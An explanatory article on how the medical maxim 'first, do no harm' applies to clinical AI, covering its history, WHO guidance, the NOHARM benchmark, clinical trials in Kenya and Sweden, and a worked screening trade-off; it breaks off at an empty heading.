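# "First, Do No Harm" and Artificial Intelligence in Medicine

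## The maxim, the duty behind it, and the WHO's version for AI

"First, do no harm" is a maxim of medical ethics, often quoted in its Latin form, *primum non nocere*. Doctors use it as a reminder that a treatment can leave a patient worse off than the illness would have. Clinicians, regulators and critics now apply the maxim to artificial intelligence.

Clinical AI means any AI system whose output bears on the diagnosis or care of a patient. Such systems read X-rays and other scans, warn hospital staff that a patient is getting worse, and answer medical questions from doctors and the public. Many are clinical decision support, software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient. Whether the maxim counts against using clinical AI depends on how it is interpreted, and doctors have long disagreed about that.

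### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "first, do no harm" does not come from the Hippocratic Oath, as many people believe. In Michael North's translation of *The Hippocratic Oath* (2002), a Greek text that scholars often date to the 4th century BCE, the new physician promises to use diets that will benefit patients, and then adds, "I will do no harm or injustice to them." The promise not to harm comes after the promise to help, and nothing in the sentence ranks either above the other.

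Another Hippocratic text, the *Epidemics*, comes closer to the maxim. Aronson (2021), in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, translates its advice as "to do good or at least to do no harm". Galen, who wrote a commentary on the *Epidemics* in Roman times, recalled that he had at first thought this rule unworthy of Hippocrates. He changed his mind after watching other physicians bleed patients, or give them medicines and wine, at the wrong moment. The passage in the *Epidemics* also lacks the word "first". In *Letters to the Editor*, the editor who replied to LeCroy cited the ethicist Albert Jonsen's finding that the Greek does not support the Latin *primum*.

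The Latin phrase dates back to at least 1814. Smith (2005), in *Origin and Uses of Primum Non Nocere*, searched writings back to the Middle Ages and found nothing earlier than 1860, when an English author credited the saying to the 17th-century physician Thomas Sydenham. The historian Thomas Morris later searched a much larger stock of digitised books and, in *Do no harm*, traced the phrase to an 1814 surgical treatise by Alexis Boyer, Napoleon's surgeon. He found no good evidence that Sydenham ever used it. Morris also noticed that the Christian writer Lactantius, in the early 4th century, had put not harming first and doing good next in very similar Latin. The link to Lactantius is more of a guess, since it rests on similar wording.

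Early surgeons used the maxim to identify patients for whom an operation's risks outweighed its likely benefit. Boyer cited it against operating on a cataract too soon, because a premature operation could do more harm than good. In 1838 Charles Deval cited Boyer's precept against operating on a patient with a cataract in only one eye, who could still see with the other and had a lot to lose. Neither man opposed cataract surgery as such. The surgeon Lewis Stimson, whom Aronson quotes, said in 1879 that the maxim was "not intended to reduce us to the rank of simple spectators". He took it as a reason for better diagnosis and more skilful treatment.

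### One duty or two

The maxim rests on the duty not to inflict harm, which philosophers call nonmaleficence. The related duty to help, beneficence, includes preventing and removing harm. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made both terms standard in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, which lists them alongside justice and respect for autonomy as the four principles of medical ethics.

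Beauchamp and Childress separate the two duties partly because nonmaleficence tells a doctor to refrain from something (do not kill, do not cause pain, do not incapacitate), while beneficence tells a doctor to act, as Della Croce (2023) explains in *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence*. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* also quotes their argument that our duties not to injure others are "more stringent than our duties to benefit others". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, we owe it to everyone impartially not to harm them, and the law can reasonably punish us if we do, but we may choose whom to help, within limits, and the law seldom punishes us for not helping.

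Beauchamp and Childress hold that the duty covers risk as well as injury, and that a person can breach it without meaning any harm. Their test is due care. According to Della Croce, a doctor can fail it in two ways, by knowingly imposing an unreasonable risk on a patient or by carelessly imposing one without noticing. Likewise, a hospital that installs a diagnostic program without checking whether it works on the hospital's own patients could fail the test, however good its intentions.

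William Frankena (1973), in *Ethics*, instead counted not inflicting harm as one part of beneficence, alongside preventing harm, removing harm and doing good. The Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of principles for research on human subjects, also places this duty under beneficence. Frankena nevertheless ranked not inflicting harm ahead of preventing or removing it, as Nikolic (2026) points out in *Beyond Primum Non Nocere*. Beauchamp and Childress separate the duties but hold that nonmaleficence is only *prima facie*, meaning that it binds unless another duty outweighs it. Whether there is one duty or two therefore does not determine which consideration should take priority when they conflict.

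The British doctor and philosopher Raanan Gillon took up that question in *Medical ethics* (1994), which treats all four principles as *prima facie* commitments and sets no fixed order among them. He argues against giving nonmaleficence automatic priority because anyone who tries to help a patient risks harming that patient, and a doctor who always put nonmaleficence first could never take that risk. Doctors therefore have to consider the duties to help and to avoid harm together, and aim for a net benefit. Gillon still keeps nonmaleficence as a separate principle because we owe it even to people whom we have no duty to help.

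Bernard Gert held nearly the opposite view, that only the rules against causing harm bind everybody. He saw helping as an admirable ideal that becomes a duty only for people whose role requires it, such as doctors. Few people working on clinical AI are doctors. If Gert is right, a software company with no patients of its own might have a duty only to avoid causing harm, unless it has taken on something like a professional role. Gillon's argument from net benefit would then apply better to the hospital than to the company that supplies it.

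### The strict reading and the weighing reading

These disputes leave two ways to read the maxim. On the strict reading, not inflicting harm takes priority over any benefit. On the weighing reading, a doctor compares the harms and benefits of each option, including doing nothing.

Chemotherapy shows why nobody can follow the strict reading. *Primum succurrere; first hasten to help* (Longo and Armitage, 2025), written by two oncologists who treat lymphoma, argues that the one sure way to do no harm is to do nothing. Lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, is almost always fatal without effective treatment, and the drugs that can cure it are toxic and sometimes kill. One early combination, known as MOPP, cured many people of Hodgkin lymphoma but gave about 5% of the long-term survivors a second cancer, acute myeloid leukemia. Vincent DeVita, who developed the treatment, replied to critics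 that it was better to die of leukemia tomorrow than of Hodgkin's disease today. A doctor who held to the strict reading would have had to withhold the drugs, because it counts leukemia caused by treatment as harm done by the doctor, but not a death from untreated lymphoma.

Their account of dosing illustrates the reading of the maxim as weighing harm against benefit. Oncologists often give cancer drugs at the highest dose a patient can tolerate, but what counts as tolerable depends on what the patient stands to gain. Most would set the limit lower for metastatic pancreatic cancer, where the drugs offer little hope of cure, than for acute leukemia.

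The strict reading has defenders. *Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* (2019) argues that nonmaleficence prevails over the other principles, using the example of a patient in minor pain who asks for a massive dose of morphine. The maxim seems to explain why the doctor should refuse, but simply weighing harm against benefit leads to the same decision, because the patient would gain little and could lose a great deal. The example sets nonmaleficence against the patient's wishes, but only a case with a large benefit at stake could show that avoiding harm comes first.

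A subtler defence narrows the word "harm". Beauchamp and Childress, following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, distinguish setting back a person's interests from doing so wrongfully. In an example Della Croce discusses, a surgeon who amputates a leg for good reason and with consent harms the patient in the plain sense but does not wrong them. If the maxim forbids only wrongful harm, it allows surgery and chemotherapy. This version keeps the wording of the strict reading, but someone must still decide which harms have a good enough reason, and for a treatment that means weighing it against the alternatives.

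The old doctrine of double effect offers another way to reconcile the maxim with treatments that harm. It permits an act with a bad effect if the person does not intend that effect, does not use it as the means to the good one, and has a proportionate reason. The doctrine covers the nausea that comes with chemotherapy, but Nikolic shows that it fails for a growing group of treatments that work by causing injury. A radiologist who blocks a tumour's blood supply, for example, intends to starve the tissue. A defender can reply that the doctor aims at the disease and not at the tissue, but the same reasoning would excuse almost any harm done for a further good.

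Nikolic also argues that medicine has no harmless option. An untreated disease, a missed diagnosis and a delayed decision all carry expected harm, so a doctor is always choosing among harms. In Nikolic's view, the maxim still requires anyone who would injure a patient to show that the good is proportionate, that no less injurious route exists, and that the patient consents. *"Primum Non Nocere" in Interventional Oncology for Liver Cancer* reports the ethicist Daniel Sokol's rewording of the maxim, "first do no net harm".

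This seems right for one doctor and one patient, but it applies less well to AI. Nikolic defends it partly on the grounds that the person harmed by a treatment is normally the person who benefits from it, and has agreed to it. A program that screens a whole population may find a cancer in one person and send another for a needless biopsy. The second person is then harmed by a program that benefits the first, and quite possibly nobody asked either of them. Weighing one person's harm against another's benefit needs more justification than weighing harm and benefit within one life, and the weighing reading alone does not provide it.

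The two readings also differ over which mistakes count. An error of commission is doing or recommending something that should not be done, and an error of omission is failing to do or recommend something that should be. *The use of point-of-care sonography in primary care* gives an example of both. A doctor can cause harm by doing an ultrasound scan unnecessarily or without the skill, and also by not scanning a patient who needs it. The strict reading is concerned with commission, while on the weighing reading an omission can be just as bad. The NOHARM benchmark, which tests medical advice from language models, counts both kinds of error.

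Clinical decision support can lead its users into errors of commission or omission. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes a doctor's oversight a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug because the software suggested it commits an error of commission. If the software fails to flag a dangerous result and the doctor, relying on it, does not check, the error is one of omission.

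### The WHO guidance of 2021

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, gave the duty its best-known form for AI in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. WHO (2021) released it on 28 June 2021 as the first global report on AI in health. A group of 20 experts in medicine, public health, law, human rights, technology and ethics had worked on it in a process of about 18 months. They settled on six principles, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2022) later republished in its own edition:

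- Protect human autonomy. People should remain in control of medical decisions, and patients' privacy and consent need protection.
- Promote people's well-being, their safety and the public interest.
- Make AI transparent, explainable and intelligible. Developers should publish enough about a system, before its use, for others to question it.
- Foster responsibility and accountability. Trained people should use the system under suitable conditions, and anyone it harms should have a route to redress.
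- Ensure inclusiveness and equity, so that the benefits reach people regardless of age, sex, income, ethnicity and similar characteristics.
- Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable, which covers continuing assessment in real use, the environment and the effect on health workers' jobs.

The maxim appears in the second principle, which begins with the flat statement that AI technologies should not harm people. The experts say a system should meet regulatory requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy before anyone uses it. After that, funders, developers and users such as hospitals share a continuing duty to measure its performance, confirm that it works as designed, and look for any detrimental effect on individual patients or groups.

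The same principle also covers diagnoses that patients cannot act on. If a phone app detects a disease in a district where nobody can get or afford the treatment, a correct diagnosis may bring only fear and stigma. WHO's experts do not forbid such uses, but they ask for careful management, a balance against any duty to warn the person, and safeguards against discrimination. An accurate program that helps patients in one place can therefore harm them in another, and testing its accuracy would not reveal this.

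The experts also treat the decision to use AI at all as an ethical question. They warn against "technological solutionism", the habit of using technology to try to fix problems whose causes are social or economic, and against overestimating what AI can do while basic health services are underfunded. Even if an AI system injured nobody, a health ministry might do better to spend the money on more nurses or on a cheaper test that already works.

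Read alone, parts of the second principle sound strict. The experts write that preventing harm requires that the use of AI cause no mental or physical harm. No diagnostic system could meet that standard, since every one sometimes alarms a healthy person or misses a sick one. But among the basic requirements behind the six principles, the experts list both avoiding harm, which they label "do no harm", and promoting well-being, where they call for balancing expected risks against expected benefits. The provision about untreatable diagnoses also involves such weighing. On the whole, the guidance supports reading the principle as a call to weigh harms against benefits, with the burden of proof on those who want to use the system. The second principle puts no matching duty on a hospital that declines a system that works. The closest provision is the call for wide and fair access under the principle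 of equity.

None of this is legally binding. The ITU labels its edition "informative" and places mandatory provisions outside the document's scope. WHO can recommend that a government pass a law, but enforceable rules for AI products come from national regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt gave reasons to doubt how much lists of principles like WHO's achieve, though he was writing about AI ethics in general and before WHO's guidance existed. He argued that principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim and owe patients a legal duty of loyalty, and because their profession has long-standing norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and means of punishing those who fail. AI developers have little of this. The best reply is that clinical AI is a favourable case,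 since much of it reaches patients through doctors and hospitals who do work under those duties, and WHO asked governments to add legal ones. But this reply does not help when someone puts a medical question directly to a chatbot.

### What WHO has added since

In October 2023 WHO published a companion document that gave regulators more detail on documenting a system, managing its risks over its whole life, and validating it for its intended use. WHO made the larger change in January 2024, when it issued guidance on large multimodal models. These general-purpose systems, like the ones behind popular chatbots, accept more than one kind of input, such as text and images, and generate new content in reply.

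WHO kept the six principles and mainly changed how it assigns responsibilities. One company may train such a model with no medical purpose in mind, another may adapt it for health care, and a hospital may then use it, so the guidance assigns duties by stage to the developer, the provider and the deployer. It covers patients who consult a model on their own, a case the reply to Mittelstadt leaves out. It also names automation bias as a risk for both patients and professionals, who may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught or hand over difficult choices they ought to make themselves.

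The recommendations to governments are firmer than those of 2021. WHO wants a regulator to assess and approve models intended for health care. For models in large-scale use, it calls for mandatory post-release audits by independent third parties, with published results that show how outcomes differ by age, race or disability. It also asks governments to consider compensating injured patients without requiring them to prove who was at fault, because a patient may be unable to show which of the companies involved made the mistake.

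Governments have been slow to follow. In November 2025, WHO's European office published a survey of 50 countries in its region. Nearly two-thirds were already using AI to assist diagnosis, but fewer than one in ten had legal standards for who is liable when a health AI system causes harm.

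## How harm from clinical AI is measured, and the harm of doing nothing

Most tests of medical AI check whether a model gives the right answer. They provide little information about what could happen to a patient whose doctor acted on wrong or incomplete advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for measuring that risk. The benchmark, which the team revised in July 2026, counts the potentially harmful advice that language models give on realistic medical cases and compares every model with a reference that recommends nothing.

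### How NOHARM scores medical advice

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist with a question about a patient. Wu and colleagues began with 4,356 consultations from 2023 and 2024 and kept 100, ten in each of ten specialties, changing some details to conceal the patients' identities. Specialists then chose ten further changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether a model's advice stays consistent.

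In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wants to stay on an immunotherapy drug despite a severe reaction to an infusion. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was to hold the next dose, speak to her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. The answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was to go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as stronger and free of errors.

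To build a scoring key, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad things a doctor might do in each case, and merged the duplicates. That left 4,249 actions, including tests, prescriptions, referrals and advice to the patient. Three physicians from a panel of 29, most of them specialists, independently rated each action.

The panel used a nine-point scale. A rating of 7, 8 or 9 means a doctor should take the action, and that omitting it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. A rating of 3, 2 or 1 means a doctor should not take the action, and that taking it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. Ratings from 4 to 6 mark actions whose value is uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. The raters had to judge whether each action's expected benefits outweighed its expected harms, so the scale interprets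 "first, do no harm" as a rule to weigh harms against benefits.

Another language model then compares each answer with the key. It agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

The main score, called F1, combines two simpler measures. Precision is the share of a tool's recommendations that are right, and recall is the share of the needed actions that it recommends. Suppose a patient needs ten actions, and a tool recommends six of them plus two wrong ones. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

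F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two. A tool therefore cannot get a high F1 by recommending everything, which would give it low precision, or by making only one safe suggestion, which would give it low recall.

Plain F1 would count a forgotten leaflet and a missed cancer test equally, so Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose that omitting one of the ten needed actions in the invented case would cause severe harm, and omitting any of the other nine would cause mild harm. The total weight is then 33. The tool's weighted recall is 6/33, or about 0.18, if its six correct recommendations are all mild items, and 29/33, or about 0.88, if they include the severe one.

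The researchers chose these weights because they produced stable rankings of the models. The weights are not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and a patient might weigh the two harms quite differently.

### The results, and what "Do Nothing" stands for

The potential for severe harm arose in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for the "Do Nothing" reference. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the answer left out something essential. Doctors may find omissions hard to catch because an incomplete answer can look complete.

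Specialist medical tools that search guidelines and journals before answering did better than general-purpose models, but that ranking may not hold elsewhere. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a *Nature Medicine* comparison in which general-purpose models did better than specialist tools. The toolmaker OpenEvidence objected that models had already seen some of the questions. Wu and colleagues kept 70% of their cases private to guard against this. They also found that having a second model review the first one's advice could reduce harm, but only when the final reviewer was a strong model.

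Wu and colleagues conclude from the "Do Nothing" result that anyone who wants to do no harm must also consider "the harm of maintaining the status quo". The principle is sound, but the 37% is weaker support for it than it appears. A reference that recommends nothing cannot make errors of commission, so its score is the share of cases in which all three experts thought that leaving out some action could cause severe harm.

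That share is high partly because of how the cases were chosen. In every case, a doctor had found the problem difficult enough to ask a specialist, and reviewers then looked for clinically significant cases. For patients with colds or sore backs, doing nothing would often be the right plan. Doing nothing is also not what would have happened to the Stanford patients without AI, since they had a doctor who was already seeking help.

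The comparison also depends on whether one counts cases or errors. In the December 2025 version, which tested older models, doing nothing led to potential severe harm in a larger share of cases than any model did. But it resulted in only 29 severe errors in total, while each of the two weakest models made about 40, often several in the same case. That version also included a baseline that chose actions at random. Omissions made up 64% of its severe errors, compared with 77% for the real models, so some of the predominance of omissions is due to how the test is constructed.

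Wu and colleagues concede that preventing harm traditionally counts as beneficence. On Beauchamp and Childress's division, most of the severe errors in NOHARM are then failures to help, and a defender of the strict reading of "first, do no harm" could argue that the benchmark mostly measures something else. This objection is weaker when a doctor has asked the tool for advice. A human consultant who forgot to mention an essential test would have failed to take due care, even though the error was an omission.

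The harm in NOHARM is also only potential, because no patient received the advice. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as rates of real injury. Their automated grader was strict and often scored an action as omitted if an answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. The raters came mainly from academic medical centres, and the researchers told them to ignore cost. Several of the researchers consult for Google, whose models were among those tested.

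### What physicians gained from AI

An ordinary doctor working without AI is a fairer comparison than "Do Nothing." For the July 2026 version, Wu and colleagues ran a randomized crossover study with 101 physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases: two with conventional resources such as internet searches, two with a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The same grader scored all 606 plans using the same key.

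Access to AI significantly improved the physicians' scores, but many of them made little use of it. Only 72 of the 101 sent the assistant any messages, and those 72 averaged 1.8 messages per case. The transcripts show that physicians often left out good recommendations the assistant had given them. If they had added everything it suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant itself, evidently because the physicians and the model missed different things.

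That last result depends partly on a scoring method that rewards completeness. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports a similar gain in a separate test, where physicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after they reviewed AI recommendations. It also notes that doctors usually write short notes that put the most important things first. A scoring key that penalizes omissions more than extra tests will favour answers written like checklists.

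Wu and colleagues checked for this by penalizing very long answers, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. They also gave the physicians nearly the same instructions as the models. These steps don't fully show how much of the physicians' gain would reach a patient, because a doctor may know to do something but not write it down.

### Whether clinicians follow the right advice

A benchmark cannot measure how clinicians will act on advice during a working day. Kucharski cites a worrying report from Kenya that clinicians were more likely to adopt an AI tool's harmful recommendations than its beneficial ones. The primary study is *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026).

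One study examined AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private company in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff who see patients there are clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. In the version studied, a clinician clicked a button to get feedback on a patient's record. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 such encounters from July to September 2024.

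The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and clinicians acted on them in 67 of those (58%). Clinicians acted on beneficial advice, which removed a risk, in more encounters (118), but that was only 22% of the times the tool offered it.

The two percentages are hard to compare. Beneficial advice counted as followed only if the clinician changed a risky plan, while some of the harmful advice merely endorsed what the clinician had already written. The researchers re-examined the cases flagged as major and found that most involved such endorsements or other omissions, and few were clear-cut errors. People accept agreement more easily than correction, which may explain much of the gap. The study had no comparison group, and a check of patients' follow-up records found no injuries from the harmful advice.

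In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy on test questions from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. Helpful changes to their answers outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

The same experiment shows that automation bias can grow when advice appears to be backed by evidence. When the model's advice carried a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But their resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. Some may have approved of a source because they already believed the answer. Even so, the result raises a concern about the specialist tools that did best on NOHARM, because such products often include citations and the benchmark did not test their effect.

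### From fewer errors to healthier patients

Penda redesigned AI Consult to check each record automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but could overrule it. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in early 2025 by clinicians with and without it.

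Independent physicians who did not know which visits involved AI found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. At first, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as it would have raised for colleagues without it. The tool's effect grew after Penda began coaching staff and showing them how they compared with their peers. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting.

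*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) addressed the larger question of whether fewer recorded errors would mean fewer patients harmed. The trial at Penda included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, and randomized the clinicians rather than the patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

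Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial.

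The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. His colleague Alastair Denniston adds in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even a real improvement in a clinician's reasoning may change few outcomes.

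Clinicians' responses to the alerts may also have affected the results. Reviewers judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five. The trial also tested GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. It gives good evidence that this tool did not commonly cause serious harm at Penda, but not that better advice made patients healthier. It also shows why potential harm measured on a benchmark can overstate actual injury, at least among patients who would mostly have recovered anyway.

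### Whether doctors lose skill

If relying on AI weakens doctors' own skills, it could also harm patients they treat without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. It included only colonoscopies done without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after.

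The share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* sets out the main objection, that this was a before-and-after comparison without randomization. Seasonal variation, other trends or a change in the mix of patients could have lowered the rate. For instance, if doctors tended to switch the software on for patients they thought likely to have growths, the remaining examinations would have found fewer.

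A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

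Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the risk is greatest in a hospital that uses AI for only some examinations, or whose system suddenly fails. The Norwegian evidence also has weaknesses, since some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase and the polyp measure is less well validated than the adenoma rate.

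Clinicians may also learn from using a tool. In Korom and colleagues' study at Penda, the share of visits in which the AI group's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had begun to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. The study did not test whether this improvement would last if the tool were removed.

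## When withholding a diagnostic AI does more harm than deploying it

A hospital that declines an AI tool keeps the errors its doctors already make. Whether that is safer depends on how the tool would change the number of missed diseases and false alarms, and on how much each harms patients.

### The basic calculation

Withholding a diagnostic AI does more harm than deploying it if its extra correct detections would prevent more harm than its extra false alarms and slower effects, such as doctors' loss of skill, would cause. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags, so a test with low sensitivity misses many sick people. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, so a test with low specificity raises many false alarms, which lead to worry, further scans and sometimes a needless biopsy.

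Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 60 have the disease. With AI, sensitivity rises from 75% to 80%, so the programme finds 48 of the 60 cases instead of 45. But specificity falls from 97% to 96%, which means about 99 more false alarms among the 9,940 healthy people. Dividing the extra false alarms by the extra cases found gives the price of each case:

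(9,940 × 0.01) / (60 × 0.05) ≈ 33

Deploying the AI therefore does less harm than withholding it only if one missed case is worse than about 33 false alarms. Harms that develop more slowly raise that threshold. If loss of skill eventually caused the programme to miss one more case per 10,000 people, the net gain would fall to 2 cases and the threshold would rise to about 50 false alarms.

Calling back 33 healthy people for another scan may be justified to find one more case of a fast-growing cancer that early treatment can cure. It would not be if each false alarm led to surgery, or if early treatment made little difference. The number of false alarms per extra case depends on how common the disease is. In a specialist clinic where 600 of every 10,000 patients have it, the same software would find 30 more cases and raise 94 more false alarms, or about 3 per case.

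Read strictly, "first, do no harm" rules out the tool because it adds false alarms, however many extra cases it finds. The same reading would also rule out the programme without AI, which already raises about 298 false alarms. On a reading that weighs harms against benefits, the programme should deploy the tool if a missed case is worse than 33 false alarms.

A tool that finds more cases overall can still harm some patients. It might find 8 cases that doctors would have missed and miss 5 that they would have caught. Deploying it would leave those 5 people worse off, and the strict reading of "do no harm" has more force for them than for people whom doctors would have missed anyway.

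### Staged release and the cost of waiting

Nobody knows a tool's real effect on sensitivity before it is in use. If a country screens a million people a year and the disease is as common as in the first example, 6,000 of them have it. A change of 5 percentage points in sensitivity then means 300 more cases found each year if the tool outperforms expected practice, or 300 more missed if it does worse. In a pilot of 50,000 people, the same change would affect only 15 cases.

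That is the main argument for releasing a tool in stages, but a small pilot provides limited information. It would include 49,700 healthy people, enough to measure specificity to within about 0.2 percentage points, but only 300 sick people, so a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The pilot would soon show whether the tool raised too many false alarms, but it might not show whether the tool missed more disease.

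Waiting has a price as well. If the tool really does add 5 points, each year spent on the pilot leaves 285 cases unfound among the people outside it. Whether the pilot is worth that depends largely on how easily the programme could withdraw a bad tool. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the tool adds 5 points and a 25% chance that it loses 5. The expected results over ten years, assuming that one year of use reveals the truth, are as follows:

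| Policy | Expected extra cases found over ten years |
|---|---|
| Release everywhere, withdraw after a year if it fails | 2,175 |
| Pilot for a year, then release if it works | about 2,030 |
| Release everywhere, with no way to withdraw | 1,500 |

The easier it is to withdraw a diagnostic AI, the stronger the case for releasing it immediately. But a hospital that has signed a long contract or cut its staff may find it hard to go back. Missed cases also take time to appear, because a patient with an undetected tumour may feel well for a year or more. Both are reasons to start small, then expand quickly while some patients still receive care without the AI for comparison.

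### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial of AI in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to Sweden's standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sent lower-risk mammograms to one radiologist and higher-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them to check.

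The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Some are new tumours, and others are tumours that the radiologists missed at the screening.

| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
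| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Both groups had about 15 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, so the trade-off in the invented example hardly arose. The trial team had reported in 2025 that AI reduced the number of screen readings by 44%.

The result for interval cancers is weaker than some coverage suggested. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show only that AI was no more than 20% worse, and they did. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 centimetres (38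 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

The trial did not show whether AI-supported screening saves lives, which would take many more years of follow-up. It also did not show how many of the extra cancers detected were overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have troubled the patient. Treating such a cancer exposes a woman to surgery or drugs for no benefit.

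The results give some reason for concern. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the groups were randomly assigned, both should have started with roughly the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would have been found later, ones that would never have been found, or the result of a chance difference between the groups. Detecting a cancer is a clear benefit only when earlier treatment helps, yet the sensitivity figure counts every detected cancer as a success. Results from later screening rounds could help distinguish these explanations, because tumours that AI found early should be missing from those rounds.

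Even so, MASAI makes it hard to defend withholding this kind of tool from a programme like Sweden's. The tool did not increase false alarms, radiologists had much less to read, and the gain in sensitivity held across age groups and levels of breast density. The evidence applies less directly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so the software would save fewer readings.

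### Microsoft's diagnostic system

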